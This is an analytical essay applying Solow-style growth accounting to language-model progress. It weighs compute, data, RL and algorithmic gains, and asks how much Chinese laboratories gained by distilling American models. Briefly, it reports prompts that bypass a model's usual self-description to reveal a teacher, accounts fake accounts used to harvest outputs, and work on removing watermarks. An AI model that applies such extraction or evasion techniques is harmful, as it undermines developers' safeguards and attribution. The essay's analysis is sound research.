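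American output per hour of work roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow calculated that more capital per hour accounted for about an eighth of the increase, and the residual, A, for the other seven-eighths. He called A "technical change", but only as shorthand for any shift in the production function, so it included better schooling as well as new inventions.

Abramovitz (1956) called the unexplained part of growth a "measure of our ignorance" in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*. He later described it as "the grand legatee of all the errors of estimate" in the figures for output and inputs.

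In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), Jorgenson and Griliches tried to shrink the residual by measuring the inputs better. An hour of work from a better-educated worker counts as more labour, and a machine that runs two shifts supplies more capital than one that runs one. Counting only hours and machines leaves those differences in the residual. After corrections like these, inputs explained nearly all of the growth in their figures, though other economists disputed some of the corrections.

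The price assumption has problems too. According to *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, a true measure of technology shouldn't change when demand for a product rises or falls. In many industries the residual does change, mainly because firms have market power and increasing returns to scale.

### The same sum for a model

For language models, Y is a measure of capability and the inputs might be pretraining compute, RL compute and training tokens:

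$$g_Y = \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,g_i + \text{residual}$$

Growth rates here are in log units per year, where 0.69 is a doubling and 1.4 is about fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year (1.6 log units) and growth in data sets at 2.5× a year (0.9 log units).

A percentage score makes a poor Y because it can't keep growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. They assume that better algorithms act like extra compute, so Y = F(AC), where C is training compute. If γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute, the growth equation and its solution for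 A are

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_C$$

In log units, this residual is a compute-equivalent gain per year. Multiplying it by γ gives Solow's residual, which is in units of output.

In an invented case, output grows by 1.5 log units a year and compute by 1.4.

| Elasticity γ | Inputs counted | 1.5 ÷ γ | Input growth | Residual | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
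| 0.55 | Own compute | 2.73 | 1.4 | 1.33 | 3.8× |
| 0.45 | Own compute | 3.33 | 1.4 | 1.93 | 6.9× |
| 0.55 | Own and teacher compute | 2.73 | 1.9 | 0.83 | 2.3× |

Changing the elasticity by 0.1 nearly doubles the apparent rate of algorithmic progress, and few studies can pin it down that closely.

The last row concerns distillation. When a developer trains a student model on the answers of another company's model, the teacher, the student's compute figure includes only work on the student's own chips and omits the teacher's very large training run. If the teacher's answers improve the student, output rises without a matching rise in measured inputs, and the difference appears in the residual as algorithmic progress. An analyst can instead treat the teacher's training compute as another input. Suppose it grows by 1.5 log units a year, and a 1% increase in it helps the student a third as much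 as a 1% increase in the student's own compute. It then adds 0.5 to input growth, and the residual falls from 3.8× to 2.3×.

Only growth in the teacher's contribution enters this sum. If teacher data raised the student's score as much as tripling compute would have, both last year and this year, it explains none of the improvement between the two years.

### Where the weights come from

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ in size but share their training methods. Within a family A is constant, so the slope of log horizon against log compute is γ. A single slope of 0.454 fitted both families well after they adjusted for models trained on too little text for their size. The points still levelled off somewhat at high compute, which suggests that γ may fall as compute grows.

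Applying that slope to the non-Chinese models in METR's data gives a residual of 1.265 log units, or about 3.5× a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9× to 37×. Whitfill and colleagues also caution that an elasticity estimated from two model families may not hold for others.

Without such a family, an analyst might copy Solow and read the weights off the budget. Suppose a developer divides its compute between pretraining (C₁) and RL (C₂) to make ln Y as large as possible. At the best split, the last unit of compute adds the same amount in either stage, so

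$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{C_1} = \frac{\varepsilon_2}{C_2}$$

The elasticities are then proportional to spending. If pretraining received 80% of spending and RL 20%, a total elasticity of 0.55 would split into 0.44 for pretraining and 0.11 for RL.

A post on the forum LessWrong claimed that language models owe far more of their abilities to imitating text than to RL. By the post's estimate, RL might take half of the training compute and still supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the weights. A commenter asked why companies would then use 20% or more of their compute for RL. Companies should shift compute between the two until the last unit used for RL improves the model about as much as the last unit used for imitation.

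The post's author agreed that information and capability differ and reworded a heading that had conflated them. Pretraining teaches a model many facts that nobody will ask about, while RL improves the skills that companies want. Another commenter pointed out that pretraining has steeply diminishing returns, with ten times the compute removing only about 11% of the remaining avoidable error.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, since a stage's share of the budget can differ from its share of the ability. Growth accounting needs each stage's marginal contribution, which favours the commenter's approach, but only if companies have equalised marginal returns across stages. They may not have, because RL at this scale is recent, tasks with checkable answers are limited, and companies train for what customers will pay for, not for the analyst's benchmark. If a shortage of tasks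 held RL at 20% of compute when its true elasticity was 0.20, an estimate from spending shares would be 0.11, about half the real value.

### Inputs that multiply each other

Solow's identity is exact at an instant but only approximate over a year, because the elasticities change as the inputs grow. Let x₁ and x₂ be the growth so far, in log units, of pretraining and RL compute, and suppose that

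$$\ln Y = 0.4\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + 0.05\,x_1x_2$$

The last term makes the two inputs complements, as pretraining and RL were in the chess experiments. If both inputs grow by 2 log units, about sevenfold, ln Y rises by 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2. An analyst who uses the initial elasticities, 0.4 and 0.1, predicts a rise of 1.0 and finds a residual of 0.2, although the technology did not change. With the final elasticities, 0.5 and 0.2, the prediction is 1.4 and the residual is −0.2.

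Averaging the elasticities at the start and the end gives exactly 1.2, but it splits the interaction equally between the inputs, as the Shapley value does. How to split it hardly matters for national economies. If both inputs grew by 3%, the interaction would be only 0.3% of the total.

A new stage is harder to handle, because an input that starts at zero has infinite log growth. Large-scale RL on reasoning problems was roughly such a case. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The faster rise would appear as a jump in algorithmic progress in an account with pretraining compute as its only input.

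### Splitting progress into compute, data and algorithms

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the rate of algorithmic progress estimated in such a study can change about tenfold with the choice of performance target. Algorithms get little credit when the target is easy enough for an old model to reach with extra compute alone, and almost all of it when the target is so hard that an old model might never reach it.

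Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted the accuracy of image classifiers to a formula containing compute, data and the calendar year. The year stands in for all improvements that the other two terms miss, so its coefficient serves as the residual. Because the formula is nonlinear, comparing coefficients does not give each factor's share of the gain, so they used Shapley values. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms accounted for 65% of the gain and compute for 35%. From AlexNet to a later model, ViT-H/14, algorithms and compute each accounted for about 44% and data for the rest. Both models cut AlexNet's error by about 24 points, so gains of the same size can have quite different sources.

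Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known law for pretraining loss, in which N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

They then let effective N and effective D grow exponentially with the calendar year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That compounds to a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a log scale, algorithms accounted for around 40% of the growth in effective compute. When the team instead used Shapley values to divide up the fall in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, algorithms accounted for 22% of the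 gain from a 2012 network to Gopher, a 2021 model, and only 7% of the gain from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

Larger models and better methods tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the estimate is biased if laboratories choose how much compute to use based on improvements that the data doesn't record. For example, if laboratories with better unrecorded methods trained smaller models to save compute, compute would look less useful than it is and the residual would be too large. If they trained larger models, the bias would go the other way.

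The formula also can't separate better data from better use of data. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer, and *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* also objects to using it for whatever compute doesn't explain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that crossed model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with data sets from OpenWebText (2019) to UltraFineWeb (2025). Most of the gain appeared to come from the data, but the article calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Better data is still a result of research, but an analyst who wants to isolate the effect of pretraining methods would have to subtract the gain from data.

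### Developers, scale and the missing teacher

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) splits the residual further. It uses the scores of 809 non-reasoning models, released from late 2022 to early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. It regresses the log-odds of a model's score on its compute, release period and developer, which leaves a remainder specific to the model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and release in the latest period rather than the earliest adds 0.69. The later release therefore raises the score as much as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute.

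Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 47% remained unexplained. Those shares describe differences between models, so to explain growth, Mertens and colleagues compared pairs of models, measuring all changes in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Best model, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%, Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
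| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model's own remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold and accounts for more than the whole gain in score. Among small models, the score held steady even though compute fell about 50-fold, and shared progress and the developer account for this in roughly equal parts.

Mertens and colleagues say the developer effect may include teacher models, and the second comparison shows how much that can matter. Nvidia says it made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and then distilling the original into the smaller version on 94 billion tokens. At 6 operations per weight per token, that is about 10^21.4 FLOPs, which matches the figure in the regression, so the regression seems to count only the distillation. The larger model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, or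 about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. Including that would change Minitron 4B's compute from one-fiftieth of Flan-UL2's to nearly six times as much. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student overstates the student's total, since a developer can reuse a teacher many times, but leaving it out understates the total.

Nvidia and Microsoft have the two largest developer effects in the regression, and each is about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Microsoft's small Phi models are known for training on text written by larger models, so part of Microsoft's advantage may also come from teacher compute.

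The frontier result has a different weakness. It relies on outside estimates of the largest commercial models' size and training data, because little public data on those models exists. Leaving them out did not change the main pattern.

### Progress that depends on scale

All of these accounts assume that a better algorithm multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tested this by trying to rebuild Ho and colleagues' factor of 22,000 from its parts. They trained small models with and without the main innovations since 2012. The separate efficiency gains over an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, multiplied to 21.7×, but a model with all the innovations was only 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM.

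Most of the missing efficiency appeared when the team compared the two kinds of network at larger scales. The transformer's advantage was 7.9× at an easy target and 29× at a harder one, and extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023 gave 352× for the early transformer. Later guidance on how to divide compute between weights and data added 3.7×, and innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale added 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×. The transformer and the compute guidance, whose benefits do depend on scale, account for 88% of that total in logs. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights. But the two changes still accounted for more than half when the team varied the key exponent gap by 25%.

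When a method's advantage grows with scale, growth accounting can show a residual even if no method has improved. Suppose error falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The old method needs compute of C^(b/a) to match the new one at C, so switching to the new method is equivalent to multiplying compute by C^(b/a − 1), which grows with C. If b/a is 1.4 and compute grows by 1.4 natural log units a year, measured progress is 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 log units, or 75% a year, even if nobody has improved the new method since it was introduced.

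The growth rate depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but by 0% relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

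*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that growing compute may have led researchers to find algorithms that favour large scale. If compute were limited for a long time, they might look for methods that improve small runs instead. Past data can't settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The published rates are less consistent than they look because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources put efficiency gains at 3× to 4× a year, but one is the rate for pretraining, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and one comes from the falling price of running models.

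Other methods give much larger estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and finds rates from 1× to 50× a year across three model families. Its central estimate for models at the frontier of algorithmic quality is about 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability falls. The weighted average over capability levels is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×. Its forecast for the coming year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

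| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss | 2.8× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, including post-training | 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, frontier of quality | 9× |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 16× or 60× |

Catch-up estimates are probably higher than pretraining estimates partly because later models can learn from earlier ones. Distillation, reasoning training and tuning for the benchmarks all raise a newer model's score at a given amount of pretraining compute. Pretraining estimates leave out most of these gains, so they understate how fast a follower can improve.

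Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, also found a residual in a randomised experiment that gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of thirteen language models or none. Each year of model progress cut the log of task time by 0.083. A tenfold increase in compute cut it by 0.061, and compute grew about sixfold a year, so Merali attributes 0.048 of the yearly reduction to compute. Merali calls the remaining 0.035 "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". It includes users learning to work with the models as well as better algorithms.

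Merali reports a split of 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms, but the compute effect has a p-value of 0.31. That implies a 95% interval for compute's contribution from about −0.05 to 0.14, so compute could explain none of the gain or more than all of it. The regression behind the compute estimate also omits release dates, so the estimate probably includes some algorithmic progress, because newer models tend to be larger. The result also depends on which output is measured. Grades for the models' unaided work on analytical tasks rose with compute, but grades for people working with the models stayed at about 4.3 out of 7, so by that measure there was no growth to divide between compute and algorithms.

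### What the residual contains

| Component | How it enters the residual |
|---|---|
| Data quality | Token counts treat all text alike |
| RL | Pretraining compute leaves it out, and one elasticity rarely suits both stages |
| Distillation | The teacher's compute belongs to another run or another company |
| Elicitation | Better prompts, tools and agent programs raise the score of unchanged weights |
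| Experiment compute | The final run excludes the runs that found the recipe |
| Benchmark contamination | Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions |
| Measurement error | Mistakes in output, inputs or elasticities all end up here |

An error in output growth changes the residual more than an equal error in compute growth. If leaked test questions add 0.1 log units a year to measured output, the residual rises by 0.18, because output growth is divided by an elasticity of 0.55. If compute grew by 1.5 log units a year instead of 1.4, the residual falls by only 0.1.

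Experiments are probably the largest input that most accounts omit. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If final runs' share stays constant, final-run compute and total compute grow at the same rate, so g_C is still right. But the experiments produce the better algorithms, so the residual also depends partly on compute.

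Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of ideas, in which E is experiment compute, λ sets the returns to it and β sets how fast new ideas become harder to find:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing by A shows that growth in A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that growth to stay steady, the numerator and denominator must grow at the same rate, so g_A = (λ/β) g_E. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95. If experiment compute also grew by 1.4 log units a year in the invented case, the predicted residual would be 1.33, which equals the entire residual in the first row. Also counting researchers as an input, with an estimated weight of about two-thirds and staff growing 1.6-fold a year, lowers the prediction to 0.74. Either way, growth in research inputs explains a large part of the residual, and slower growth in compute would reduce it.

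A company behind the frontier can skip some of those experiments by reading papers, studying a rival's model or training on its answers, so its final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, and Anthropic had accused it of the largest of the three distillation campaigns. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% when Denain and Wu leave out its video models. With three companies and wide margins of error, we can't tell from these shares whether learning from a rival's model had replaced any of the experiments.

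## Estimating the contribution of teacher data from outside the laboratory

Outsiders studying a rival's model usually have only a handful of published scores. They have no checkpoints, training logs or second training run, and company-wide compute figures are no substitute. The scores can't determine how much teacher data contributed, but an analyst can use them to calculate exact limits on its contribution.

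### Bounds from a few scores

Suppose an outsider knows only three cells of the invented combination table: 20 for the pretrained model, 50 after web and teacher data (W+T), and 70 after RL. The teacher's Shapley value then depends on five missing scores:

$$\phi_T = \tfrac13\big[v(T)-20\big] + \tfrac16\big[50-v(W)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(T,R)-v(R)\big] + \tfrac13\big[70-v(W,R)\big]$$

Collecting the known numbers gives

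$$\phi_T = \frac{150 + 2v(T) - v(W) + v(T,R) - v(R) - 2v(W,R)}{6}$$

Assume that adding a stage never lowers the score. W alone and T alone must then score between 20 and 50, because W and T together score 50. The remaining three scores must lie between 20 and 70. The teacher's credit is highest when recipes with teacher data score as high as possible and recipes without it score as low as possible, and lowest in the opposite case.

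| Missing score | Highest credit for T | Lowest credit for T |
|---|---|---|
| T | 50 | 20 |
| W | 20 | 50 |
| T+R | 70 | 20 |
| R | 20 | 20 |
| W+R | 20 | 70 |
| Shapley value of T | 40 points | 0 points |
| Share of the 50-point gain | 80% | 0% |

In the high case, web data is useless alone and RL works only after teacher data. In the low case, web data teaches everything that the teacher could have taught. Both cases fit the three published scores exactly. Without the score of 50, the upper limit would have been 100%, so publishing that checkpoint's score narrows the range by only a fifth.

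Suppose the outsider then learns that a pipeline without teacher data, W+R, reaches 50. The formula becomes

$$\phi_T = \frac{50 + 2v(T) - v(W) + v(T,R) - v(R)}{6}$$

The highest value is now (50 + 100 − 20 + 70 − 20)/6 = 30 points, or 60% of the gain. The lowest is (50 + 40 − 50 + 0)/6 = 6.7 points, or 13%. The full table gives 51%, which is within both ranges. Another run with teacher data alone, which scores 45, would narrow the range to 30–57%.

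The W+R score narrows the range for the removal effect much more. Without it, removing teacher data could lower the laboratory's score by anything from 0 to 50 points. With it, the drop is exactly 70 − 50 = 20 points. A government that wants to know what the laboratory would lose without any teacher therefore needs one extra score, while someone who wants to divide the credit needs five.

These ranges would be wider without two assumptions. The first is that no stage lowers the score, which can be false, as when a round of SFT reduced R1's factual recall. Without this assumption, scores could take any value from 0 to 100, and three known cells would allow a teacher share anywhere from −83% to 150%. The second is that the pipeline without teacher data belongs to the same laboratory. Outsiders normally have to use a score from a different company with different data and chips. If that score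 of 50 could be wrong by 10 points in either direction, the range would widen from 13–60% to 7–67%.

### Counting exchanges and tokens

The most concrete public evidence about Chinese laboratories is the number of times they queried American models. Anthropic's February figures differ greatly between the three laboratories it accused. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign through about 25,000 fake accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

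Lambert, in Interconnects, assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and estimated that the February campaigns totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compared this with the 20 billion tokens of SFT data used to train Olmo 3. The table applies his assumption to each campaign.

| Accused laboratory | Exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 |
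| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 14–36 |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the February total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the other two laboratories' tokens could meaningfully improve post-training.

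Averaging hides these differences. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that even a third of the tokens would exceed the 6.4 billion in R1's SFT data by orders of magnitude. A third of Lambert's estimate would be 8 to 21 times that figure, or about one order of magnitude, but DeepSeek's actual share would be smaller than R1's data set.

Anthropic's later figures are larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, more than the mid-training corpus of most open models.

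Chinese commentators reject the accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls distillation a standard industry technique and says the allegations are an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang's request for comment.

Even if every count is right, the number of tokens is a poor guide to the gain in capability. An exchange about a software project usually includes a long prompt of code, so Claude may have read most of the tokens and written only a few. Some uses also produce little text to train on. A laboratory that asks Claude to grade an answer gets only a score, and one that asks Claude to clean a data set, which Lambert describes as the most common and fairly benign use, may use many tokens to keep a few good ones.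 Anthropic says that one proxy network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so an analyst also has to decide which exchanges to count.

Other errors go in the opposite direction. The counts cover only the campaigns that one company detected, and a laboratory could have used other American models. A small amount of teacher data can also have a large effect. In one case, a model distilled with fewer than 920 examples beat models trained with RL alone. However, Lambert reports that adding a particular teacher's outputs often makes a student unexpectedly worse.

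CNAS infers more from the same evidence, arguing that competitive companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they ran such campaigns without benefiting from them. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the companies expected the gain to exceed the cost, which may have been small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, and the accused operators may have paid less, because ClawBeat's account mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. A few million dollars is little to a company that trains frontier models, so even a modest improvement would justify the expense.

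MiniMax's behaviour is more informative about the value of a better teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Its staff evidently expected the new model to teach something that the old one couldn't. That expectation is a clue about the replacement effect, but it doesn't show whether MiniMax's model learned more from the new teacher.

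### The compute that a teacher saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate the gain from distillation directly by asking whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute. Its main evidence was the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. It estimated that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

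The difference probably has more to do with the benchmarks than with the teacher. Going from the distilled model with 32 billion weights to the one with 1.5 billion lowered the MATH score only from 94.3 to 83.9, but lowered the GPQA score from 62.1 to 33.8. Because size affects MATH scores so little, an ordinary model would need far more compute to gain a few points on MATH, and any method that gains those points looks very efficient.

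Epoch AI therefore looked for cases in which a model kept most of its ability across many benchmarks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Because its recipe combined distillation with other improvements, Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation saved. OpenAI's small models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The first saving is in tokens and the second in weights, and neither converts precisely into compute. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

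Several caveats from Epoch AI make that guess weaker for a frontier model:

- Distillation works less well as the student shrinks relative to the teacher.
- Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, particularly where a task needs a lot of factual knowledge.
- Leading companies can keep their best models to themselves.
- Reasoning in many different environments still requires large-scale RL by the follower itself.

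The R1 experiment also differs from buying answers through an interface because R1's text included its complete reasoning, while American companies mostly hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such reconstructions may well teach less than R1's own traces. The data was otherwise the kind an outside customer gets, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen models on text that R1 had written. A footnote to Epoch AI's essay incorrectly says that the distillation used R1's token probabilities.

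A compute saving can be converted into time if we know how fast a laboratory's effective compute grows. With g as the saving and G as yearly growth,

$$\text{months saved} = 12 \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln G}$$

Suppose actual compute grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its effect by 3, so G is 15. Cutting the compute needed by a factor of 3 then saves about 5 months, and cutting it by a factor of 5 saves about 7. If chip controls held the laboratory's compute growth to a doubling each year, G would be 6, and the same cuts would save about 7 and 11 months. Distillation therefore saves more time for a laboratory that is short of chips. The formula assumes that teacher data acts like a constant multiple of compute and that the laboratory would otherwise have followed the same path. The time is saved only once, because teacher data that is equally helpful every year doesn't raise the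 growth rate.

Epoch AI's data on open and closed models shows the problem with another method an outsider might use, which is to compare a Chinese model's compute with an American model's and attribute the difference to distillation.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOPs) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
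| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. That ratio seems to be weak evidence that Moonshot gained capability by distilling other laboratories' models, because differences that have nothing to do with Chinese distillation appear to be as large. For example, xAI used almost eight times as much compute as OpenAI and scored lower. Epoch AI labels both American compute figures speculative, so the ratios could be some way off.

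### A model trained without a rival's answers

A better comparison uses a strong model that had no outside teacher. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes one with about a trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, none of it synthetic, and added 3.55 trillion tokens in mid-training. The model had not been trained on reasoning traces before RL began, though the team did use self-distillation.

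The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes it as level with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. In a blind comparison over 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a laboratory needs a rival's answers to get near the frontier. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so Microsoft matched it on this benchmark in just under four months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models in 2026 is also four months. The first figure comes from a single coding test and the second from an index of many benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that distillation is what keeps followers so close.

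Microsoft's result gives the W+R score from the invented table, but only for its own pipeline. Microsoft pretrained on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and faces no American chip controls, so Moonshot or MiniMax might have scored much lower without a teacher. Microsoft also published no version of the model trained with a rival's answers, so even for Microsoft's pipeline, nobody can calculate a teacher's contribution by subtracting one score from the other.

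Microsoft's data may also contain text from other models. Microsoft says it tried to avoid and remove AI-generated content, but reasoning traces are now common on the public web and AI-written code is common in public repositories, so some probably got through. If the filters missed 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, the model was trained on 30 billion tokens of AI text, more than the whole SFT data set of Olmo 3. In the small-model experiments with school and zoo stories, whether RL worked depended on whether relevant examples made up 0.1% or 1% of pretraining, but the threshold for a model like Microsoft's is unknown.

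Leaked AI text would raise the score of the model trained without a teacher, which would shrink the teacher's measured contribution. As with DeepSeek's web data, this matters when estimating how much a model gained in total from other companies' models, but not when deciding whether to close accounts.

### Resemblance to a teacher

Investigators can also look for traces of a teacher in the student's text. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures. The first detects contradictions in a model's statements about its identity, and the second scores how similar its responses are to another model's at several levels of detail. Most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation on these measures, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

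*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, interprets this work as showing that Chinese models learned from Western ones. When the researchers used prompts that bypass a model's usual description of itself, responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

Doubao's low score is some evidence that the measures detect something real, because its developer, ByteDance, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models. But base models scored higher than post-trained models, which makes the scores harder to use as evidence about deliberate distillation. If the scores mainly reflected answers bought from a teacher, they should rise during post-training, because developers mostly use such answers in SFT. A more likely explanation is that base models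 pick up AI text from the web, and post-training then teaches them their own name and style.

A student's resemblance to its teacher could measure the gain from the teacher's data only if the two rose together in a known way. To establish that, researchers would have to train students on several known amounts of one teacher's data and record both the resemblance and the rise in score. The relationship could easily be weak. A few hundred short examples might make a model call itself Claude without improving its mathematics. Conversely, a developer could delete every mention of Claude from the training data but keep the worked solutions. Two models may also write similar answers because they learned from the same textbooks or because a question has only one good answer.

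A more direct test looks for watermarks, statistical patterns that a company hides in its model's text. Cheung cites a statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is much harder to explain by coincidence than a phrase, but it too shows only that the student was trained on the text. The absence of a watermark doesn't rule out such training, since Cheung reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military have worked on removing watermarks while keeping the teacher's capabilities.

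Epoch AI considers a related method that compares which words each model uses unusually often and arranges the models in a family tree. One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because it has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

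### Dates and gaps in months

Dates can rule out some claims about distillation, because a student can't have learned from a teacher that didn't exist yet. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and critics immediately attributed the result to distillation. In a post on his natolambert page, Lambert argues that Fable 5 came too late to have had much effect as a teacher for K3 or for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Earlier models could still have been teachers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, about three months before K3, which is probably enough time to collect data and run SFT.

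Gaps in months are weaker evidence. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 doesn't show that distillation has roughly halved that gap, because the two averages cover different groups of models and different periods, and many other things changed between them.

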